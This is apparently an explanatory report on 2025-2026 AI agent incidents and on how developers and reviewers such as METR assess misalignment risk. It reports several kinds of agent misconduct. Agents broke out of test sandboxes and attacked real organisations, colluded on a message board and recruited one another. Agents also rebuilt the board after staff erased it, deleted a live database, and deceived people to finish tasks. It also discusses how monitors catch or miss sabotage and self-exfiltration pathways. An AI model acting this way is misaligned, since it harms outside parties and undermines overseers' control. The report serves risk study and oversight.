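Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. One was a company that Claude Opus 4.7 mistook for its fictional target. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package outside the test. In the third, a research model's target expired after 24 hours and the model attacked an unrelated machine instead. It stopped when it identified the machine as outside its exercise.

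During cyber tests in July, AISI's agents had access to the open internet and acted against real people and organisations. Bouke quotes the institute's explanation that a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to wrongly believe that no solution existed. According to AISI's report, the agents carried on instead of stopping.

Models from other developers behaved differently in similar circumstances. Google's Gemini broke into outside systems three times during tests by the security company Irregular, and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. Many of OpenAI's agents knew that they were attacking a real company and did not stop.

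### Why the incident rates cannot be pooled

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs is a poor way to compare developers, because the rate depends on which agents count as exposed, even within a single incident. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. That is a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI started, 58% of the 1,200 or so that used the message board, and over 90% of the 533 that were active on the board as the attack gathered pace. The first figure is the most useful for estimating how often such a test goes wrong, while the last is more useful for estimating how likely an agent is to join in once it has found others already attacking.

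The counts from Anthropic and AISI again have different denominators. Anthropic's three breaches arose from different circumstances in its cyber evaluations, so a rate across all its runs would include many where the target worked and the agent had no reason to look elsewhere. AISI's affected runs involved a prompt that made the exercise seem impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that agents breach an outside system in 5% of faulty runs and in no others. An evaluator who examines 100 runs, all faulty, will find a rate of 5%, while a developer with 100,000 runs, 100 of them faulty, will find 0.005%. The rates differ by a factor of a thousand although the agents behave identically, and a pooled rate would not describe either set of runs.

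Incident counts also depend on whether they count breached organisations, affected runs or participating agents, since one run can breach several organisations. To compare developers fairly, an assessor would need to know how many of each developer's runs met three conditions: the task could not be completed, an outside system was within reach, and somebody would have noticed a breach. The published accounts do not give these numbers on a common basis.

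For a risk model, it is better to estimate solvable and unsolvable tasks separately. If an agent were 47 times as likely to overstep on an unsolvable task, and 22% of tasks were unsolvable, as in ExploitGym if every unsolved exercise was impossible, those tasks would account for 93% of the oversteps. If only 1% of tasks were unsolvable, they would account for about a third. Removing impossible tasks would then help much less in ordinary work than in a hacking test. (The 47 describes which exercises agents discussed, so using it for individual attempts is only a rough illustration.)

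### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke collected 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 and checked what each report said about the task, the barriers and any attempt to stop. In 19 incidents, the agent could reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. In six, the agent could not complete its task within its limits, and nine other reports do not say whether it could. Thirteen reports state that the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help. Only one of the 22 reports says whether the agent had a way to stop, and the quit command in that incident did not work.

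These counts cannot show how often agents overstep, because developers write reports when something has gone wrong. If barriers blocked 50 attempts before one succeeded, the report usually describes only the successful one. The audit also requires an official account of each incident, such as one from the developer or a government body, so it favours incidents at large AI companies. Only one of the 22 cases happened in ordinary deployment, and two were staged experiments with no effect outside the sandbox. When a second reader checked whether each task had been feasible, the two readers agreed in only 55% of cases. Most disagreements arose because one reader inferred an answer that the report did not state.

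Of the 102 evaluations in the same audit, 87 record whether an agent overstepped or broke its instructions, but only 23 distinguish, even partly, between attempts that a barrier blocked and attempts that succeeded. Evaluators could fix this with little effort by logging blocked attempts.

### Wider records of harm

Most recorded harm from agents is more ordinary than the attack on Hugging Face. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 92 of them, an AI system failed without any attacker, and 87 of these failures caused real harm. All 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a widely used security benchmark, begin with an attacker's instruction, so a developer can't use it to learn whether an agent will delete the wrong files on its own.

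Of the 336 cases in the registry in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. This share does not estimate the chance that an agent causes harm, partly because security researchers publish many demonstrations that hurt nobody. Leaving out the website with the most entries raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest raises it to 40%. Each event also counts once, however many people it affects. Kumar and colleagues state these limits and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Their second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels, which made the check weaker than a separate classification.

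### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

A report may blame an incident on a cause that had little to do with it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) test such explanations with a system called ROGUE-AI. They rebuild each incident offline in two versions that differ only in the suspected cause, and run current models on both.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. A replication of this incident has two versions. In the first, the project's automatic tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes the data. In the second, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half the sessions of the first version and in none of the 15 sessions of the second. This result supports the report's explanation, and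 developers can run the same replication on later models.

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the suspected cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. In the main runs, these models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. Older or weaker models added 23, and another 16 succeeded in later rounds, after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing detail of the product. Together these make up the 89% that ROGUE-AI gives as its headline result. The 53% figure is the better guide to how many of the reported failures can still happen.

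The sample starts from 253 public reports, so it over-represents incidents that people write about. The researchers checked the reports against their sources, corrected 76 of them, and found two that their own sources contradicted. One of these attributed the deletion of a finished television season to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed it to human error. Of the 72 suitable incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. The registry shows the same pattern, but it also draws on public reports and probably shares many cases with the sample, so it is not independent confirmation.

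The researchers rebuilt only the first step of the Hugging Face case. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 on separate machines and gave half of them a task they could not finish because another agent had received their decryption key. Of these 35 agents, 11 posted requests for their key when a configuration file listed a shared message board, but none of 70 did when the same line listed a read-only mirror instead. In runs with an explicit rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 still posted, although those runs also included a sentence about scoring that may have added pressure. No agent that held a key opened the board, so the requests did not get any agent its key.

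The replication shows how readily agents start using an unassigned channel. It provides no evidence about whether they would go on to attack another company, which would depend on real flaws in OpenAI's systems. Three other incidents in which agents left a model evaluation did not reproduce at all, because the rebuilt task gave the agent no reason to reach an outside machine. ROGUE-AI therefore works better for ordinary accidents than for the cases most relevant to extreme risk. Most of its simulations also run for no more than 26 turns, whereas some of OpenAI's agents ran for days.

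### What earlier work foresaw

| Earlier expectation | What happened in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|
| An agent that hijacks computers does not need to pass identity checks | Agents used leaked credentials and other companies' servers |
| One cause can defeat many safeguards at once | A single package server gave isolated agents both a message board and a route to the internet |
| Staff may notice a danger without the right people acting on it | A team saw the message board in May, but the leaders of the July response did not know what it was |
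| Agents cheat more when they have no accepted way to stop | Agents rarely gave up, and mostly discussed exercises that no model had solved |
| Agents that gather resources will also resist being switched off | Agents gathered credentials, but some deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others |

The last row, which comes from the instrumental convergence argument, is the clearest mismatch. On the message board, "recruiters" persuaded agents to risk failing their own exercises when those agents had little budget left. Part of the argument held, since OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own exercise and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But they sought these resources to pass a test. The accounts of the Anthropic and AISI cases also describe agents trying to finish an exercise, and none of these cases is evidence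 that an agent wanted lasting power.

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that current systems were not capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control, though they were improving at working autonomously. The summer's events did not disprove this under the report's strict definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the runs. But the report had also listed recovery from basic errors in long workflows as a weakness of leading systems. Five months later, agents rebuilt their message board after staff had erased it and kept projects going when individual runs ended. The weakness mattered less once hundreds of agents could take over each other's work, and tests of single agents would not have shown this.

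Some experts cited in that report expected monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had a system that reads models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement afterwards, using monitors it had improved with what it learned from the incident. Monitoring also helps only if people act on the alerts, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

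### Early warning or failed isolation

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and so does one of the independent investigators in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A United Nations scientific panel treated it as an early warning of humans losing control. On this reading, agents have shown that they will knowingly break limits, cooperate without permission and attack outsiders, and more capable agents will do the same with worse results.

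The alternative reading is that companies gave agents hacking tools and impossible exercises in badly sealed environments, with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and scaffold of its public product. This strongly supports the alternative reading, but a 100-fold reduction may still leave a serious risk. If the rate in the test were 1%, the reduced rate would mean 100 cases in a million similar runs.

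OpenAI's training records are evidence that poor isolation was not the only cause of the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training rewarded some of this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also increased. Better isolation would have prevented the attack but not removed these tendencies. Both explanations can be true, because an escape requires an agent that tries and a barrier that fails. They differ on how much danger remains once the barriers are repaired, which further tests could settle.

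| Test of the same model | Result that suggests an early warning | Result that suggests failed isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a permitted way to give up | It still looks for a way out | It stops and reports the problem |
| Seal the environment and log blocked attempts | It keeps trying new routes | It rarely tries |
| Give it ordinary work with normal safeguards | Serious attempts continue | Attempts almost disappear |
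| Offer access that would outlast the task | It takes and keeps the access | It ignores the access once the task is over |

The independent investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. In the most thorough investigation, they would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. The investigators could not even run the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had quarantined its weights. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not run the model either.

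## Reaching a verdict and having it reviewed

Someone has to decide, based on the evidence, whether a developer may keep training, using or selling an agent. Test scores and incidents are not enough to decide this, because they often support different conclusions and do not determine how much risk is acceptable.

### Three ways to state a conclusion

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer starts with a main claim, such as "this agent will not cause a catastrophe while it maintains our servers", divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. One smaller claim might be that the agent cannot read its own model files, and the evidence might be an outside tester's check of the permissions. Reviewers can then challenge the claims one at a time. But the writer knows the conclusion in advance, so they can easily leave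 out evidence that doesn't fit any of the claims.

A risk report describes how large the writers think the risk is, without arguing that it is below a set limit. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for this reason. The writers can be candid more easily because they have less need to reach a particular answer. However, readers may not learn what finding would have made the company stop.

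The simplest way to reach a verdict is to compare a result with a risk threshold. This is quick to check, but an agent just below the threshold gets the same verdict as one far below it. A capability threshold also doesn't account for safeguards, and the developer can change it. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons between its February and August 2026 reports.

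### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" for any future model that passed a certain capability threshold. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. No model had passed the threshold by October 2025, so the pilot was practice. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They did not think these two claims were enough, so they also assessed the main routes to sabotage separately.

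Anthropic (2025) took more than two months to publish its report after completing the main draft on 20 August, and the report includes only limited discussion of newer models.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* notes that the model had in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and had aggressively acquired login tokens. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argued in part that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. That argument weakens as models improve. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examined narrower abilities that sabotage would require, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that a monitor cannot read.

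Anthropic published its next full report on 14 August, describing its models as of 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents.

A company can also get a rating wrong because it doesn't know enough about its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, and that in August Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents was also incomplete. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three breaches, then found a fourth in a set the scan had missed while it was collecting transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside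 review therefore improved the evidence before the reviewers reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts that found no other incidents as severe.

### The August risk model, factor by factor

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out a formal risk model for misalignment. It estimates the expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned computations in the models covered, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. A computation counts as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Honest mistakes do not count, so an agent that starts thousands of copies because of a faulty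 health check would fall outside the risk model.

The total has three parts:

R = R(covered) + R(uncovered) + R(engineered)

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm through one of eight pathways. In two of them, a model undermines safety research, either by holding back effort broadly or by sabotaging particular work. In another two, it helps later misaligned models by hiding flaws in code or poisoning training data. In the next two, it copies itself to outside machines or keeps a rogue deployment running inside the company. In the last two, it carries out sabotage at other AI developers or interferes with decisions in major governments. Uncovered risk also comes from misalignment that arises naturally, but the harm follows some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI model plants on purpose.

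Anthropic then divides the covered risk into three kinds. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind:

risk = P(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

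| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | Not rated separately | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low expected harm (claim 4) | Included in the previous rating | Low (claim 5) |

The high probability in the first row has the strongest support because Anthropic has observed the behaviour. The rating for harm is also based on observed cases, but it depends on a judgement that the models were only trying to complete their tasks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi accepts the low rating for catastrophic harm but worries that Anthropic is too confident in this reading of its models' motives.

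Nobody can measure how often an unknown kind of misalignment occurs. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies on alignment tests, experience with earlier models, and experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave. Concluding from these measurements that such misalignment is "very unlikely" takes judgement. The case against context-dependent misalignment is weaker, and Anthropic says it is less confident in it. Zvi thinks this case amounts to little more than "our experience suggests this". He adds that the hidden condition that triggers the misalignment might be a model's confidence that it is not in a test, or a chance to gain a lot, in which case context-dependent misalignment could be as dangerous as pervasive misalignment.

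The share of harm that safeguards prevent is partly measurable. Anthropic argues that a model would need several attempts to cause most kinds of serious harm, that monitors would see many of them and catch at least one, and that staff would then act. Suppose a plan takes 20 suspicious actions, and monitors see 80% of them and flag 20% of what they see. Each action then has a 16% chance of being flagged, and the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. For a plan with only one action, the chance is 16%. A company can measure how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but it can only guess how many actions a real plan would take. The 97% figure also depends on the model having no information about which actions the monitors miss. Zvi also doubts that staff would act, because they already see and tolerate milder misbehaviour, so a dangerous case might not stand out.

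Claim 6, on safeguards against pervasive misalignment, is almost entirely a judgement. Zvi rejects it because misalignment this widespread could remain unknown only if the company's detection methods had already failed.

The two other parts of the total also rest on judgement. Anthropic argues that few people would have both the motive and the skill to plant misalignment without detection. It treats the risk from outside its eight pathways as low because it considers those pathways sufficient. Zvi compares this to testing a model on its training examples, because Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight dangers in mind, and success against them is weak evidence about a danger nobody listed. Kaplan and Garrick tried to solve the same problem with their category of "other", which at least has its own probability.

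The formula therefore organises Anthropic's judgements more than it calculates a result. "Low" times "low" has no definite value when one "low" might mean 10% and another 0.1%. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote that its claims implied a very low covered risk but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. He also points out that engineered risk is rated "low", so the sum can't be lower than that.

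### One claim that supports most of the others

Much of the argument depends on claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's testing and monitoring. If a model can't hide misbehaviour, the absence of observed misbehaviour is good evidence that it isn't misbehaving. The models did poorly when Anthropic tested how well they could reason without writing their thoughts down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave.

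Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. This would be like a common-cause failure in a reactor, where a single fault disables several safety systems. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The figures below are invented and measure harm in number of catastrophes.

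| Kind of misalignment | If claim 1 is true | If claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.02 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.018 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008 |
| Total | 0.0007 | 0.0265 |

The total estimated risk is about 38 times as high if claim 1 is false. An assessor who sees a 10% chance of that gets an average of about 0.0033, nearly five times the total if claim 1 is true. Doubt about one claim can therefore justify a higher rating, even without new evidence about any particular kind of misalignment. In this example, more than 80% of the average comes from the case in which claim 1 is false, so better tests of covert capabilities would be more useful than refining the other factors.

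### An outside assessment of four companies

Anthropic wrote its reports about its own models. In May 2026, METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, along with confidential information about how the companies used those models. METR sorted the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

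To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were weak at stealth but strong on tasks where progress was easy to check. On a benchmark called MirrorCode, they recreated complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code, which could take a person weeks.

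To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private disclosures by the companies and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations, which is reasonable because their results depend so much on prompts. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

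To assess opportunity, METR looked at whether safeguards would stop a harmful attempt. The best models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so reading that reasoning was likely to reveal an attempt. METR also tested monitoring directly and found it caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and a skilled person could get around it.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

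The limit on agents' ability to hide applies only once somebody is investigating. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could stop its agents' runs but took days to realise that it needed to. METR's conclusion is therefore more reassuring about a company that watches its agents closely than about one that ignores early signs.

The study also covers only February and March 2026, and METR had to take the companies' word on some points, including that they had not intentionally trained models to make their reasoning look readable. The companies had the right to withdraw silently. A company that expected a bad result could have done so to avoid publicity, so readers can infer very little from other companies' absence from the report.

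METR considers repeated assessments of whole companies more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. These assessments can include internal models that the company never releases, such as Model 2. METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 cannot show whether METR's May conclusion still holds for the other three companies.

### What the reviewers disputed

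METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own reports since the pilot.

| Review | Subject | What METR saw | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material | Agreed with "very low", but doubted some of the arguments and evidence |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Evidence generally clear, more analysis needed in places |
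| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Additional non-public material | Report does not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Risk low, but methodology questionable |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but models plausibly past a threshold |

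An internal team at Anthropic also reviewed the pilot and endorsed its rating, though it had similar doubts. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but thought more time could have resolved some of the disagreements. The process led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported training changes meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful.

METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), assessed a revised version of the Opus 4.6 report. METR published it alongside its review of the original version and included an appendix on the differences between the two reviews, so readers can see how METR's assessment changed after Anthropic revised its argument.

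The sharpest criticism came in May, in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic had argued in a February report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR found significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. That conclusion could still be true, and METR did not find that the risk was high.

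Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less material by October for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight, and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the outcome as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. But even an unused veto is a problem, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have let a harsher review be published.

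METR negotiated better terms for its longer investigation. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any findings depended on the missing parts. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zvi quotes the stronger view of METR's Ajeya Cotra that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research.

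This disagreement matters even though both sides called the risk low, because an early warning threshold is supposed to prompt action while the risk is still low. It is also hard to settle. If the threshold is crossed when AI doubles the pace, the lower end of METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic (1.3 to 3 times) is clearly below it and the upper end may be above it. A developer that waits for proof will act late, so it should decide in advance whether "plausibly crossed" counts as crossed.

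METR has repeatedly accepted that the risk was low while criticising the reasons Anthropic gave. This may be because current agents are still too poor at sabotage for gaps in the argument to matter much. If so, the reviews are better evidence about today's models than about whether the same methods would detect a dangerous one. As agents improve, the verdict will depend more on the arguments that METR found weak.

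### Europe's duty to model risk

In Europe, risk modelling is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 and calls it a voluntary tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

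A developer that signs the Code commits to identifying systemic risks and writing scenarios for each. *AI Act Documents* reproduces the text, which divides the analysis of each risk into five elements:

1. Gather information that does not depend on the particular model.
2. Run model evaluations.
3. Model the risk.
4. Estimate the risk.
5. Monitor the model after release.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, risk modelling should guide the design of the tests, monitoring should feed back into the analysis, and the developer must produce an estimate of likelihood and severity. This requires more than listing test scores, which Touzet and colleagues' main complaint suggests is all that public risk estimates tend to do. In ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the next step is for the developer to decide whether the risk is acceptable before deploying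 the model. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators unless the developer cannot find a qualified one or its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. That comparison relies partly on similar benchmark results. Relying on them seems risky for agents, because models of similar ability can differ widely in how often they overstep their limits, as they did in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's replication tests.

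### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Code leaves each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Developers know the most about their models and can revise a limit quickly when a test stops being informative. METR's one-hour bound from 2024, for example, was out of date within about two years, and a regulator might have taken longer to replace it. But developers gain from a lenient limit, while most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in setting the limit.

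In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi describes the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because the company can change it at any time. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that it abandoned earlier promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. According to Zvi, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. Both Calvin and Amodei have a point. A rule that nobody can relax will tend to be weak from the start, as Zvi accepts, but he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to break it.

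Competition makes the problem harder. Anthropic reports both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that other companies have similar models. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is about 4.9%, and if one company stops, it falls only to 3.9%. Each company can truthfully say that most of the risk comes from the others, and none is responsible for the combined risk. Only a government or an agreement between the companies can limit the total.

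Amodei argued in June 2026 that governments should have the power to block the release of a model. The dispute is partly about how easily they could use that power. Calvin criticises a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which he reads as setting an enormously high bar for blocking a model and overriding significant parts of state law.

Public authorities could set a maximum probability for a given harm and leave developers to show, using current tests, that they stay below it. Such a limit would outlast individual benchmarks, and developers could not change it after seeing their results. It would also require numerical estimates that outsiders could check, whereas the factors in Anthropic's August risk model are rated only in words.
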